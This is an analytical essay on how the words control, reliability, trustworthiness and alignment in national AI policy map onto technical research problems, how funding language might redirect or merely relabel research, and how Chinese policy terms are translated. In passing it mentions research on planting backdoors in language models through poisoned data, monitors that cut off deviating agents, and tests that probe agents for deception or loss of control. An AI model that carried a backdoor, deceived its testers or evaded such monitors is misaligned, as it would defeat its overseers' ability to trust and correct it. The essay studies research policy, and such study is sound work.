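# How the words control, reliability and alignment shape national AI safety research

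## What control, reliability, trustworthiness and alignment mean, and which technical problems each names

Governments that fund research on safe artificial intelligence describe what they mean by safe in different words. Chinese policy texts call for controllable AI. The European Union calls for trustworthy AI, as the United States did for some years before it turned to interpretability, control and robustness. The same technical problems fall under all of these words: how to tell a machine what to do, test it, stop it and keep attackers out. It is an open question whether a government's choice of word changes which of these problems researchers work on. Researchers can describe their work in the funder's terms when they apply for grants, so a real change of problems (redirection) and a new label on old problems (relabelling) can look alike from the outside.

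These terms overlap in one recent American document. On June 1, 2026, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds long-range research for the US military, announced *AI Forge*, a guide for university teams who want to join a new AI programme. *AI Forge* sets out fifteen research challenges under three headings, one of which is "AI Control: Ensuring Reliable Performance". The first challenge under that heading concerns goal misspecification, where the objective that engineers train into a system fails to capture what people want from it. Most researchers who study this problem would say they work on alignment.

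Other documents classify the same problem, specification, under different headings. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016) treats it as a question of "validity". *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), an international research agenda, puts it in a chapter on "Trustworthy, Secure and Reliable Systems". Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic funder, discusses it in an agenda on trustworthy AI and calls the result misalignment. Someone who counted research by heading would find four different fields and conclude that funders disagree about priorities, when they may only be classifying the same problem differently.

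### Control

In policy texts, control usually means that people can direct, correct and stop a system. The word's technical use is older than AI policy. In the 1940s, Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wrote *Cybernetics*, a book on control and communication in living organisms and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960), he asked what happens when machines begin to learn.

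Wiener thought the problem was mostly one of time. A machine can act faster than its makers can follow, so they may understand what it did too late for the understanding to be useful. His example was a checkers program that adjusted its strategy by studying earlier games. After 10 to 20 hours of play and training, it could beat the person who had programmed it, which Wiener counted as an escape from fully effective control. A stop button does not solve the problem, because people need to know the machine's state to know when to press it. Wiener compared this to locomotor ataxia, in which patients with healthy muscles cannot stand because they receive no signals about where their limbs are.

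In Wiener's example of a bottle factory, the owner programs it for maximum productivity and goes bankrupt on a mountain of unsold bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. Wiener concluded that if people cannot interfere with a machine once it has started, they need to be certain that "the purpose put into the machine" matches what they actually want. The purpose has to be right because interruption may fail, so stopping the machine and giving it a good purpose are at least partly substitutes. Wiener treated both as part of one problem, which gives DARPA's 2026 filing a respectable precedent from 1960.

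In 2014, the philosopher Nick Bostrom used the term "the control problem" to cover both control and alignment. *Don't worry about superintelligence*, which argues against Bostrom's sense of urgency, quotes a definition of it as the problem of how to control what a superintelligence does. Bostrom divided the possible methods into those that limit what the system can do and those that shape its goals, which include much of what people now call alignment.

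Russell and colleagues used "control" far more narrowly, to mean correcting a system that is already running and has turned out to be faulty: "OK, I built the system wrong; can I fix it?" Their examples are the handover between an automated car and its driver, and human supervision of weapons. DARPA defined AI control more broadly, as techniques for building systems "that reliably execute human intent", which also covers reliability and much of alignment. The same programme's forum site, as hosted by GovSignals, instead describes control as keeping effective authority over AI agents. AI safety researchers also use "AI control" in a narrower sense, to mean limiting the harm from a model that may not be aligned.

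### Reliability and trustworthiness

Engineers usually call a system reliable if it performs as specified, without failure, under stated conditions and for a stated time. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avizienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines reliability as "continuity of correct service". The paper came out of a terminology effort that a joint committee of computer engineers began in 1980, and it remains a good source for what these words meant before AI policy adopted them.

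The two definitions classify the bottle factory differently. A factory that turns out bottles at top speed is doing exactly what its owner specified, so on the usual definition it is reliable even if it bankrupts the owner. Avizienis and colleagues would call it a failure, because they define correct service as service that implements the system's function, which is whatever people intend the system to do. A service can therefore fail either by departing from the written specification or because the specification described the function inadequately. Goal misspecification is thus a reliability problem only on Avizienis and colleagues' definition. Policy documents that ask for reliable AI rarely state which definition they use.

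Avizienis and colleagues treat reliability as one attribute of dependability, which they define as the ability to deliver service that "can justifiably be trusted". The other attributes are availability (the system is ready when needed), safety (no catastrophic consequences for users or the environment), integrity (no improper alterations) and maintainability (people can modify and repair it). They define trust as accepted dependence, and they point out that people may accept dependence without thinking or because they have no alternative. The word "justifiably" is therefore important, because everyone might trust a system that doesn't deserve it.

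Avizienis and colleagues treat trustworthiness as a rival term to dependability. They compare both terms with "high confidence" and "survivability", two other fashionable labels, and judge all four "essentially equivalent in their goals". In their introduction, they complain about the "unnecessarily confusing introduction" of supposedly new concepts for the same means, attributes and threats. They made this complaint more than twenty years before the present round of relabelling.

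In AI policy, trustworthiness has since come to cover several properties, usually reliability, robustness, transparency and fairness. Robustness was already included in 2004, defined as dependability despite external faults, but transparency and fairness were not among the attributes. An engineer and a policy official can therefore agree that a system should be trustworthy when the official is also asking for transparency and fairness, which the engineer's definition doesn't include.

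The engineers also distinguished safety from security. Avizienis and colleagues define security as the absence of unauthorised access to a system or unauthorised handling of its state, and treat it as a combination of confidentiality, integrity and availability. Safety is a separate attribute. This distinction can be lost in translation into Chinese, which uses the word *anquan* for both.

### Alignment

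Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gave one of the clearest early statements of the idea in a 2015 essay for Edge. He argued that AI research had aimed to make machines better at making decisions, which does not necessarily make the decisions better. Researchers built ever stronger methods for maximising a utility function (a numerical statement of what the machine should prefer) but took the function as given. If the function is wrong, a stronger method makes the machine more effective at doing the wrong thing.

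Russell proposed "value alignment" as a research topic in its own right and suggested inverse reinforcement learning as a method. A machine watches someone act, assumes that the person is pursuing some reward, and works out what it is. A domestic robot that sees its owner make coffee every morning learns something about when coffee is desirable, but does not learn to want coffee for itself. In the Edge essay, Russell admits that people are inconsistent and weak-willed, so their behaviour is a poor guide to their values. He calls for a machine cautious enough to consult people at length before any serious action, and his eventual goal is intelligence "provably aligned with human values".

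Nobody has shown who coined the term. *Who else prefers AI alignment to AI safety*, a discussion on the web forum LessWrong, traces it to a November 2014 essay by Russell, from which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small research group in California, adopted it. In another thread, *When was the term AI alignment coined*, a participant says they asked Russell at an event and he denied coining the name. This is hearsay, but Russell is the person best placed to know. Nobody in either thread found a use by Russell before 2014, and MIRI's first paper with "Aligning" in its title dates from the same year. An earlier candidate is a 2002 conference paper by Shapiro and Shachter on "value alignment", which hardly anyone cited. It is safe to say only that the term came into use around 2014, among people who knew one another's work.

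Paul Christiano and Russell, two of the people most associated with the topic, changed their terms in opposite directions. Christiano wrote a blog called AI Control and still preferred that name in 2016. By 2018, according to *Who else prefers AI alignment to AI safety*, it had become AI Alignment, though its subject had not changed. Russell used "robustly beneficial AI" and "provably beneficial AI" before settling on "the problem of control" in the subtitle of a 2019 book. An analyst who worked from titles alone would have recorded Christiano as leaving control for alignment and Russell as doing the reverse.

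The word "alignment" also has more than one meaning. In one common usage, a system is aligned if it is trying to do what its operator wants, whether or not it succeeds. An assistant that sincerely tries to help but does the job badly is therefore aligned but unreliable. Locking a system in a secure box counts as control rather than alignment in this usage, because the box doesn't change the system's aims. Some people at MIRI instead used "alignment" to mean achieving good outcomes by any method, which would include the box.

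### Eight problem codes

Searching texts for the four words will not show which problems they address, partly because researchers choose words tactically, but also because the words have unrelated meanings. In the introduction to *AI Forge*, DARPA hopes that teams will develop "well-aligned ideas", meaning ideas that suit the programme. Another DARPA call invites proposals in control theory for a programme on groups of AI agents. Control theory is a branch of engineering mathematics, and a proposal can use it throughout without addressing whether people can stop the agents.

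The alternative is to classify each grant or paper by the technical problem it studies. Russell and colleagues supply a useful piece of logic for this. Engineers who verify a system, they note, prove a statement of the form

*If the environment satisfies assumptions φ, then the behaviour satisfies requirements ψ.*

Even with a flawless proof of this kind, a system can still do harm if the assumptions φ are false in the real world or the requirements ψ are the wrong ones. Their example of wrong requirements is a robot vacuum cleaner told to clean up as much dirt as possible, which endlessly empties its container on the floor and cleans up the same dirt again. The requirement should have been a clean floor. Verification can't catch this mistake, because there is no separate formal definition of "desirable" to check ψ against. Work on φ and the proof is therefore a different problem from work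 on ψ, whatever each is called.

Russell and colleagues divided the research into four areas: verification, validity, security and control. Governments now also fund interpretability, tests of dangerous capabilities and fairness, which don't clearly fit any of the four, so eight codes describe the research better.

1. **Specifying goals and values.** Getting the right requirements ψ into the system. Example: a team has a household robot infer from its owner's morning routine which outcomes the owner values.
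2. **Adversarial robustness.** Keeping performance when an attacker chooses the inputs or plants material in the training data. Example: a team measures how few poisoned files are enough to create a hidden backdoor in a language model.
3. **Unfamiliar conditions and verification.** Finding out whether behaviour holds up when φ changes, or proving that it will. Example: a team proves that an automatic braking system stops within a fixed distance on every road surface in a stated range.
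4. **Interpretability.** Explaining what produces a system's behaviour. Example: a team switches off one internal component of a model to see whether it caused a particular wrong answer.
5. **Monitoring, oversight and correction.** Watching a running system, intervening, and shutting it down. Example: a team times how long an automatic monitor takes to revoke an agent's tools after the agent departs from its instructions.
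6. **Evaluation of dangerous capabilities.** Measuring whether a system could do serious harm if it tried or if someone misused it. Example: a team tests how much a chatbot improves novices' performance on laboratory tasks relevant to biological weapons.
7. **Content safety and fairness.** Preventing harmful or unlawful output and unequal treatment. Example: a team compares a model's loan recommendations for applicants who differ only in ethnicity.
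8. **Security of AI systems.** Protecting the model, its data and its supply chain from theft and tampering. Example: a team designs cryptographic signatures that reveal whether anyone has altered a model between training and use.

Adversarial robustness and security are the easiest pair to confuse. An attack belongs under adversarial robustness if the attacker only supplies data to the system, through a prompt or a web page that later ends up in the training data, and under security if the attacker gets into the system to copy the weights or replace a component. The definition of the field used by ETO, a data project that counts AI safety papers, provides a rough check on the list. Its topics cover the first five codes and the seventh, but don't include dangerous-capability tests or the theft of models.

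### The words against the codes

The table shows which of the eight codes each of the four words covers. "Yes" marks a problem that belongs to the word's main meaning in at least one of the source texts or in common policy use. "Partly" marks a problem that the word covers only indirectly or only on some definitions.

| Problem code | Control | Reliability | Trustworthiness | Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
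| Specifying goals and values | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Adversarial robustness | No | Partly | Yes | No |
| Unfamiliar conditions and verification | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Interpretability | No | No | Yes, in policy use | No |
| Monitoring, oversight and correction | Yes | No | Partly | Partly |
| Evaluation of dangerous capabilities | Partly | No | No | No |
| Content safety and fairness | No | No | Yes, in policy use | Partly |
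| Security of AI systems | Partly | No | Partly | No |

Several of these cells are arguable. Reliability gets a "no" for oversight because Avizienis and colleagues place repair under maintainability and distinguish an authorised shutdown from an outage. A system could deliver correct service for years and have no off switch. Trustworthiness gets only a "partly" for security because dependability includes integrity and availability but not confidentiality, which stealing model weights violates. Control gets a "partly" for security because DARPA places the provenance of AI components, including cryptographic signing, under control, though a stricter classification would move it elsewhere.

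Alignment partly covers fairness, depending on whose values are at stake. Unfair output is an alignment failure if the developers intend the system to be fair, but if they never thought about fairness, the system can discriminate and still be perfectly aligned with them.

Of the terms in the table, trustworthiness covers by far the most technical problems and reliability the fewest. Researchers in almost any part of the field can apply for funding for trustworthy AI without changing their work. Control and alignment overlap most on specifying goals, so a switch from one word to the other is most likely to be mere relabelling there. They differ on how to handle a system whose goals are already wrong, a problem that control addresses more fully than alignment does.

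The row for dangerous capabilities is nearly empty. Only control covers any of this work, and only because DARPA's control challenges include tests that probe agents for deception and estimate the risk of rare catastrophic failures. A government that used only the four words might well fund such work, but it would have no natural name for it. The table of contents of *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* avoids this problem with a separate chapter on risk assessment, which covers system evaluations and the risk of losing control. Whether fairness is included, by contrast, depends heavily on one word. None of the fifteen challenges in DARPA's *AI Forge* concerns fairness or content safety, which is unsurprising given that its headings are interpretability, control and adversarial robustness.

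### Classifying one text

The DARPA challenge introduced at the beginning, "Verifiable Steerability of AI Models", is a good test because it is about as long as a grant abstract and mixes several problems. It describes many AI failures as "failures of intent" that come from goal misspecification and goal misgeneralization. It calls for models that are aware of their own uncertainty and stop to ask for guidance when the stakes are high.

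The text still makes sense without the heading "AI Control" and the words "controllable", "reliable" and "steerable". Replacing them all with "trustworthy" would not change the research it describes.

The failure that the work would prevent helps identify the technical problem. Misspecification is a wrong ψ, so it points to specifying goals and values. Misgeneralization is harder to classify. DARPA describes it as a learned capability that works in training and fails in a new situation, which sounds like a false φ and points to unfamiliar conditions. Alignment researchers usually use the term for a more worrying failure, in which the system stays competent in the new situation but pursues the wrong goal, and that meaning would place it with goals. Since DARPA presents both as failures of intent, the researchers' meaning fits the passage better, even if DARPA's wording fits the first.

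The suggestions include fine-tuning, representation engineering (changing a model's behaviour through its internal representations) and built-in measures of uncertainty. They are meant to produce a model that defers to people at the right moment, which makes this work on monitoring, oversight and correction.

Teams must provide tests showing that the model keeps to the operator's intent when the task or context changes. This requirement mainly supports coding the work under goals, and to a lesser extent under unfamiliar conditions.

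Each text gets one main code and at most one other. The main code is based on the failure the text addresses, and the second on its method, if the method belongs under a different code. Here the main code is "specifying goals and values" and the second is "monitoring, oversight and correction". The limit of two leaves out "unfamiliar conditions", but without a limit any ambitious text would count towards every code.

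A careful coder could reverse the two codes and put oversight first by giving more weight to the challenge's "driving question", which is about control mechanisms and deferring to people. If goals come first, the challenge looks like alignment research under a new name, but if oversight does, "control" is an accurate description. A coder who has already seen the heading will lean towards putting oversight first, so the heading has to be removed before anyone reads the text, and at least two people should code it separately.

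## How a word in a policy could change research, and what evidence would show it

Suppose a science ministry announces that AI must be controllable, and three years later its grant database is full of projects on controllable AI. Reviewers may have favoured proposals on oversight and shutdown (*selection*). The ministry may have stopped funding another subject, such as fairness, so researchers dropped it (*exclusion*). Control engineers who had never worked on AI may have applied because the call seemed to describe their own field (*recruitment*). Or the same teams may have continued the same work and put "controllable" in the title (*relabelling*). Selection, exclusion and recruitment all count as redirection.

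Counting how often the word appears can't distinguish these four routes, because the count could rise in any of them. An analyst has to look at what the calls for proposals require, who wins the funding, what the papers are about and where people work afterwards. Most of the evidence on these routes comes from outside AI, much of it from American biomedicine, where the main funder keeps detailed records.

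### Umbrella terms and buzzwords

Rip and Voß (2013), in *Umbrella Terms as Mediators in the Governance of emerging Science and Technology*, studied "nanotechnology" and "sustainability research". They call such labels umbrella terms, meaning names that group many lines of research and link them to something the public or the government cares about. Scientists use the term to promote their work, and officials use it to justify a budget. When both settle on the same word, supply and demand "clinch", and the word becomes hard to avoid.

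The term nanotechnology became established in 2000, when President Clinton announced the US National Nanotechnology Initiative. The word dates from 1974, but many scientists in the 1990s saw no need for it and were happy to do materials science or supramolecular chemistry. The 1986 Nobel Prize in Physics for the scanning tunnelling microscope now appears in histories of nanotechnology, though neither the press release nor the laureates' speech mentioned the field. After 2000, scientists emphasized the word more in their proposals and institutes added it to their names, though some had begun doing so earlier. Publishers had launched 18 nano-journals by 1998 and 165 by 2010.

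Rip and Voß describe the early funding as somewhat indiscriminate and say it let scientists pursue their own interests, so those numbers may not show a scientific revolution. Pressure to steer the work came later. A Dutch consortium that ran from 2003 to 2010 presented its themes as basic research with some possible applications. Its successor had to relate much of its research to energy, water, health and food, and politicians pressed it to spend 15% of its budget on possible risks. An analyst might have found mostly relabelling in 2004 and some redirection under the same word in 2012.

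In sustainability research, "sustainability science", "global change research" and "earth system science" competed for the same sponsors, and no single term won. Rip and Voß mention a grey zone between research designed for the purpose and ongoing research relabelled to qualify for funding. They don't estimate its size, and their history rests on documents and their own experience in both fields, so it can show how relabelling happens but not how common it is.

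In *The politics of buzzwords at the interface of technoscience, market and society* (2014), the philosopher Bernadette Bensaude-Vincent examines a vaguer sort of word, the buzzword, using the phrase "public engagement in science" as a case study. Bensaude-Vincent concludes that people use buzzwords to establish that something is a matter of concern, build agreement around it, set attractive goals, and assemble groups that don't hold together for long. Hannah Monsrud Sandvik, summarising this work, adds that such words often identify a concern but not what to do about it. "Sustainable development", for instance, promises both growth and permanence without specifying how to achieve them. *Public engagement with science* (Weingart, Joubert and Connoway, 2021) examines science communication journals and policy documents from several countries and finds that definitions of "engagement" had become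 vaguer and more inclusive.

A vague word gives reviewers little basis for rejecting anything, so broad terms such as trustworthiness should lead to more relabelling than narrow ones such as interpretability. This is a guess, because none of these case studies measured this difference.

### Selection, and the price of moving a scientist

Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, estimated how much it costs to get scientists to change what they study. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) lets scientists propose almost any health research, but it also issues requests for applications, which set money aside for a stated subject. Myers asked how much closer to a scientist's own work such a request has to be, or how much more money it has to offer, before the scientist applies.

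Closeness came from software that compares two documents by the topics they share. If *w* is the weight of a topic in a document, the similarity of documents *a* and *b* is

*Sim(a, b) = w₁(a) × w₁(b) + w₂(a) × w₂(b) + …*

with one term for every topic. A topic gets more weight if the document uses it often and if it is rare elsewhere, so two papers that share "dengue" score higher than two that share "virus". Myers compared each request with each scientist's earlier publications in this way. The next step was a model in which scientists apply if the expected reward, given the money on offer and the likely number of rivals, exceeds the cost of moving to the new topic. The model yields an exchange rate between topic and money.

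Getting a scientist to change topic by one standard deviation of similarity takes about a fourfold increase in expected funding. The abstract of an earlier version of Myers's paper, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), puts the increase at $1 million a year, which implies a starting point of roughly a third of a million. One standard deviation is a small change. In Myers's example, a virologist has just tested Zika vaccines in rhesus monkeys, and a dengue vaccine trial in the same species would be a close next project. Testing a DNA vaccine against an immunodeficiency virus, also in rhesus monkeys, is about one standard deviation further away, though most outsiders would consider it the same kind of work.

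Similarity also mattered much more than money in the decision to apply. According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), being in the top percentile of similarity had about 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile.

The exact price may not apply to AI. A single piece of biomedical equipment can cost more than $100,000, while AI researchers can often use the same computers for a different problem. NIH staff also told Myers that they often write requests to fill gaps where the agency has no active grants. Scientists may be avoiding those areas for good reasons, which would make them look more reluctant to move than they generally are. Still, the estimated price would have to be many times too high before we could expect a new adjective in a call, with no extra money, to move many people.

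However, selection can also work by giving more money to researchers who already work on a topic, without getting others to switch. *Specialisation and experience of research teams* (2026) repeats an earlier conclusion that this is the most effective way to promote a topic. It also cites newer studies, from 2024 and 2026, suggesting that targeted funding can temporarily draw researchers away from familiar areas, and adds that such shifts may lead to less influential work. Myers is more optimistic about value for money. The published abstract reports that more productive scientists pursue targeted grants, which may more than offset the extra cost.

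If a policy word changes research through selection, the funding call should contain requirements that some previously eligible projects would fail. Awards should then shift towards the matching problem codes and towards people with a record in them. Teams in the favoured area should hire and grow, and the mix of papers across the field should change some years later, even if hardly any researchers have changed topic. It would count against selection if winners and rejected applicants proposed the same mix of problems, or if the call asked for nothing new.

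Funding calls can differ considerably from the policy behind them. After the Zika outbreak, Congress asked the NIH for research on that virus. Myers found that the resulting request covered countermeasures against a long list of pathogens, with Zika as one entry. An analyst who compared only the law and the resulting research would have missed the step where NIH staff diluted the instruction.

Analysts should count money as well as projects. *Shifting Research Funding Priorities under Geopolitical Pressure* (2026) scored the text of publicly funded projects in Estonia before and after 2014, the year Russia annexed Crimea. On its broadest measure of war-related language, the rise after 2014 was 0.0005 when every project counted equally, which is indistinguishable from zero, and 0.0029 when projects were weighted by funding. For dual-use language, about technology with both civil and military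 applications, the figures were 0.0014 and 0.0031. These changes in language are small and could include relabelling, but a count of projects alone would have missed most of the change in the larger grants.

### Exclusion

In 2003 a Republican congressman tried to cancel five NIH grants, four of them on sexual behaviour, and narrowly lost the vote. A committee staffer then mistakenly sent the NIH a much longer list of suspect grants, held by 157 researchers. The NIH reviewed and defended all the grants and withdrew no money. *The Chilling Effect* (Kempner, 2008) reports interviews with 30 of the researchers and a later survey of all 157, of whom 82 replied.

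Among those who replied, 51% had removed "red flag" words from later applications. One respondent wrote "women at risk" instead of "sex workers". A smaller share, 24%, changed the research itself, with 7% reframing their studies to make them less sensitive and 17% dropping studies or choosing not to renew them. Four people changed jobs because of the affair, and one of them left the country. These are self-reports, and the people who were most upset may have been the most likely to answer. Even so, although nobody lost a grant, the threat seems to have led researchers both to relabel their studies and to alter or drop them, with relabelling about twice as common.

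A larger test became possible in 2025, when US agencies began screening research for a list of flagged words such as "diversity" and "women". By January 2026 the National Science Foundation had reportedly cancelled or suspended 1,996 grants. For *Science under Threat?*, Rohner, Vanden Eynde and Widmer (2026) collected 28,081 economics working papers from January 2020 to June 2026. Working papers are useful here because economists post them soon after writing them. They divided US universities at the median by how much of their research money comes from the federal government, then compared papers from the two groups before and after the list appeared.

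Papers from the more dependent universities became 2.5 percentage points less likely, relative to the others, to use a flagged word in connection with gender, race or the environment. The drop appeared only after a language model sorted the words by context, not in a plain count of flagged words, which is one more reason not to rely on keyword counts.

Rohner and colleagues also asked whether economists had changed their subjects or only their vocabulary. About half of the decline came from papers whose main research question concerned gender, race or the environment, which suggests that some economists gave up topics. But as Rohner and colleagues acknowledge, a paper is counted only if it contains a flagged word. An economist who kept the same question but avoided every flagged word would look the same as one who dropped it. The estimate also falls by more than half, and loses statistical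 significance, when each author is classified by their own university instead of their team's. The result is decent evidence that researchers reacted, but weaker evidence that they changed topics.

The decline also appeared in papers that didn't acknowledge federal funding, so researchers seem to censor themselves well beyond the grants a government controls. Anyone who looks for exclusion only in a funder's own awards will therefore underestimate it.

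*Pivoting as an Adaptive Strategy to Geopolitical Tensions in U.S. Science* (2026) gives clearer evidence of scientists changing topics. American scientists who had worked with colleagues in China lost funding as relations between the two countries worsened, and they became more likely to change topic. Those who kept their old topics lost more funding than comparable scientists without such ties, while those who switched showed no significant difference. The scientists with the best prospects may also have found it easiest to switch.

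This may seem to conflict with Myers, who found that it takes a lot of money to get scientists to change topics. I suspect the difference is that scientists must take up a particular topic to win a targeted grant, whereas those whose topic is excluded can switch to the nearest acceptable alternative.

If a policy's wording excluded a research problem from funding, new calls for proposals would omit the subject or add a screening rule. Some existing awards would be cancelled, and fewer awards would be coded to that problem, whatever label they used. Papers on the problem would decline most among researchers who depend on the funder, and some of those researchers would look for other sponsors, employers or countries. Exclusion is the wrong explanation if the work continues in different words, or declines just as fast where the policy doesn't apply.

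### Recruitment

There is much less evidence on whether a word can attract a whole discipline. The idea is plausible because scientists mostly answer funding calls that look close to their own work, and the wording affects how close a call looks. Reliability engineers may see a call for reliable AI as relevant to them but assume that a call for aligned AI is meant for someone else.

Rip and Voß offer partial support. Under the nanotechnology label, researchers from different disciplines worked productively on the same objects and could meet through new journals and institutes. Rip and Voß expect these investments to outlast the word's popularity. However, they did not count researchers by where they came from, so their account doesn't show how many people the word attracted and how many the money did.

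If a funding call's wording draws researchers from another discipline into AI safety, the call will often borrow that discipline's standards or vocabulary, and its awards should include first-time grantees from the discipline. Their papers should cite its literature and apply its methods to AI problems. Over time, there should also be joint university appointments and students trained in both fields. AI has drawn people from nearly every field in recent years, so an inflow of engineers is weak evidence of the word's effect unless it exceeds the inflow from disciplines the word doesn't name.

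Newcomers can also relabel their existing work. If a reliability engineer wins an AI grant and continues to analyse the same power grid, the funder has gained a new applicant but no new AI research. Comparing the problem codes of each newcomer's papers before and after the award would reveal this.

### Relabelling

Relabelling is the easiest of the four to predict because it is fast and takes little effort. Scientists watch the policy agenda and adjust their proposals to it, in content "and definitely in terms of terminology", as Rip and Voß put it. The new word should spread within a funding round or two and appear more in titles and abstracts than in methods sections. The mix of problem codes and the list of grant winners should stay the same. A lasting change in the mix of problem codes, among authors who used to work on something else, would count against relabelling.

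Finding the same word in a grant application and in the resulting papers adds little evidence beyond finding it in the application, because the two texts are probably not independent. *Promotional Language (Hype) in Abstracts of Publications* cites an estimate that biomedical researchers spend 20 to 34 days on each application, and suggests that they may reuse the wording as a template when they write up the results.

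Automatic classification doesn't fully solve this. Myers ran the abstract of *The Elasticity of Science* through the National Library of Medicine's indexing software, which filed it under "Elasticity", a heading for the physical property of stretching and recovering.

The line between changing a project's wording and changing the research is also less clear than the definitions imply. Kempner reports that NIH officers often advised applicants to remove sensitive words, and that a few applicants found that following the advice honestly would have meant doing a different project. Others complained that the new wording made the most original grants harder to find in the NIH's database. A change of wording can therefore affect what later researchers read, even if the first team's research stays the same.

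### When researchers supply the word

The four routes all run from government to laboratory, but scientists can also bring a word into government policy, as they did with the US nanotechnology initiative of 2000. Mihail Roco, an adviser at the National Science Foundation who was well connected among nanoscientists, organised a meeting of federal agencies in 1997, and a working group spent 1998 preparing what became the initiative. In June 1999 the chemist Richard Smalley told a congressional committee that someone needed to be bold enough to plant a flag marked nanotechnology. Rip and Voß show that scientists had spent years persuading the government to adopt the word before the president used it.

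The papers that followed the policy matched it closely, but the influence ran at least partly the other way, from the research to the policy. The same could be true of any AI policy that uses a term researchers were already using, such as "alignment", which was in use by about 2014. Research that Myers cites found a similar pattern in medicine. Congress tends to request work on diseases with active lobbies, and those lobbies are more active where the scientific opportunities are better, so a field may be about to grow anyway when politicians name it.

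If a word was common in papers before it entered policy, researchers probably supplied it, but the dates alone don't prove this. Someone who hears about a coming programme, or sits on the committee that designs it, may begin to use its language a year before the official text appears. Those early papers would then be an effect of the policy. In sustainability research, the language moved from policy to science and back. A United Nations commission popularised "sustainable development" in 1987, scientists declared a "sustainability science" in 2001, and ministries and funding agencies then adopted the scientists' term.

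A policy can affect research even if it adopts a word that was already in use. Nanotechnology existed before 2000, but the funding race between governments came afterwards. To detect a policy's effect, we need to test whether work on the problem grew faster after the policy than before it.

### A checklist of tests

The first tests below need only public documents. Rejected applications are the most direct evidence of selection, but they are the hardest to obtain because funders seldom release them.

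| Test | Route it bears on | Result that suggests redirection | Result that suggests relabelling or no effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date the word in papers, draft policies and final policies | Reverse route | Work on the problem grows faster after the policy | The word and the growth both came first, and the pace didn't change |
| Delete the word from the call and compare it with the previous call | Selection, exclusion | Some previously eligible projects no longer qualify | The requirements are the same |
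| Classify awards by problem code, by number and by money | Selection, exclusion | The shares of the codes change, perhaps only among large grants | Only the titles change |
| Compare the same researchers' papers before and after | All four | Their problem codes change | Their codes stay the same under new titles |
| Count first-time grantees by discipline | Recruitment | More arrive from the discipline the word names than from others, and they work on AI problems | Arrivals rise equally everywhere, or newcomers continue their old work |
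| Search for a missing topic under other words and other funders | Exclusion | The topic declines under every name | The topic survives under a new name |
| Compare researchers who depend on the funder with those who don't | Selection, exclusion | The dependent group changes more | Both groups change equally |
| Return a few years after the grants end | Selection, recruitment | People are still working on the new problem | They have gone back to the old one |
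| Classify rejected applications by problem code | Selection | Winners and losers proposed different problems | Both proposed the same mix |

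## Reading Chinese policy texts in translation

Analysts need to know which Chinese word a policy text used before they can test how that word affected research. Most people outside China read these texts in English, after a translator has chosen between terms that can refer to different technical problems.

### The terms

Three of the main terms combine *ke* (可), which works like the English ending "-able", with a verb. *Kong* means to control, so *kekong* (可控) means controllable. *Kao* means to lean on, so *kekao* (可靠) means reliable. *Xin* means to believe or trust, so *kexin* (可信) means trustworthy. As in English, these adjectives don't specify who does the controlling or trusting.

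*Duiqi* (对齐), the Chinese term for alignment, literally means lining things up and is also the ordinary word for aligning text on a page. Murphy's *CSET-ETO Chinese Technical Glossary*, a reference list for translators, translates *AI duiqi* as "AI alignment" in an entry last modified in July 2022. Chinese writers were therefore using the term about three years before a national framework on AI risk included "value alignment" in a principle.

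*Anquan* (安全) is the hardest term to translate because it means both safety and security. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist who translates Chinese writing on AI, sometimes writes "safety/security" instead of choosing. *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*, an issue of his ChinAI newsletter, does this in the report's title and several other places, but elsewhere uses only one of the two words. The double form is clumsy, but it keeps readers from mistaking a translator's choice for the original author's.

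*Kekong* also appears in *zizhu kekong* (自主可控), which means that China controls its own supply of a technology and doesn't depend on foreign companies for it. The phrase doesn't refer to whether people can stop a machine. Xi Jinping used *kekong* in both senses at a Politburo study session in April 2025, when he asked for AI hardware and basic software that were *zizhu kekong* and, separately, for AI that was *anquan*, *kekao* and *kekong*. The first request is industrial policy and fits none of the eight problem codes.

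This phrase is especially easy to misread because *zizhu* is also the usual word for "autonomous" in "autonomous agent". A word-for-word translation gives "autonomous and controllable", which looks just like a description of AI control research.

The shorter phrase *anquan kekong* (安全可控) can refer to the security of technology supply or to the safety of AI systems, and only the surrounding text shows which is meant. In 2014 China's banking regulator told banks to adopt more *anquan kekong* technology. Foreign suppliers, who knew the phrase as "secure and controllable", took it as pressure to buy Chinese equipment. In 2019 a government expert committee used the same phrase for a principle about making AI systems transparent, reliable and open to supervision.

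### One passage in three versions

China's most detailed texts on AI risk come from Technical Committee 260 (TC260), a national standards committee for cybersecurity. TC260 works under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, and has published a version of its *AI Safety Governance Framework* every September since 2024. Version 2.0, from 2025, added a principle about trustworthy use and preventing loss of control, and the principle contains all five of the basic terms.

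In paraphrase, it calls for basic rules for *kexin* AI that cover technical protection, value alignment and joint governance. It also calls for the technology to develop in an *anquan*, *kekao* and *kekong* way, for people to guard strictly against loss-of-control risks that threaten human survival, and for AI to always stay under human control.

*Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), by CISS, a security studies centre at Tsinghua University, prints the Chinese beside an English version credited to the framework, which TC260 published in both languages. *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, independently translates parts of the principle and of an official commentary on it. ChinAI translates two of the same terms from a different Chinese report.

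| Chinese | English credited to the framework | Independent English |
|---|---|---|
| 可信应用 (*kexin yingyong*) | trustworthy application | trusted application (The Straits Times) |
| 防范失控 (*fangfan shikong*) | prevent loss of control | preventing loss of control (The Straits Times) |
| 价值对齐 (*jiazhi duiqi*) | value alignment | value alignment (ChinAI) |
| 安全 (*anquan*) | safe | safety/security (ChinAI) |
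| 失控风险 (*shikong fengxian*) | uncontrolled risks | loss-of-control risks (The Straits Times) |

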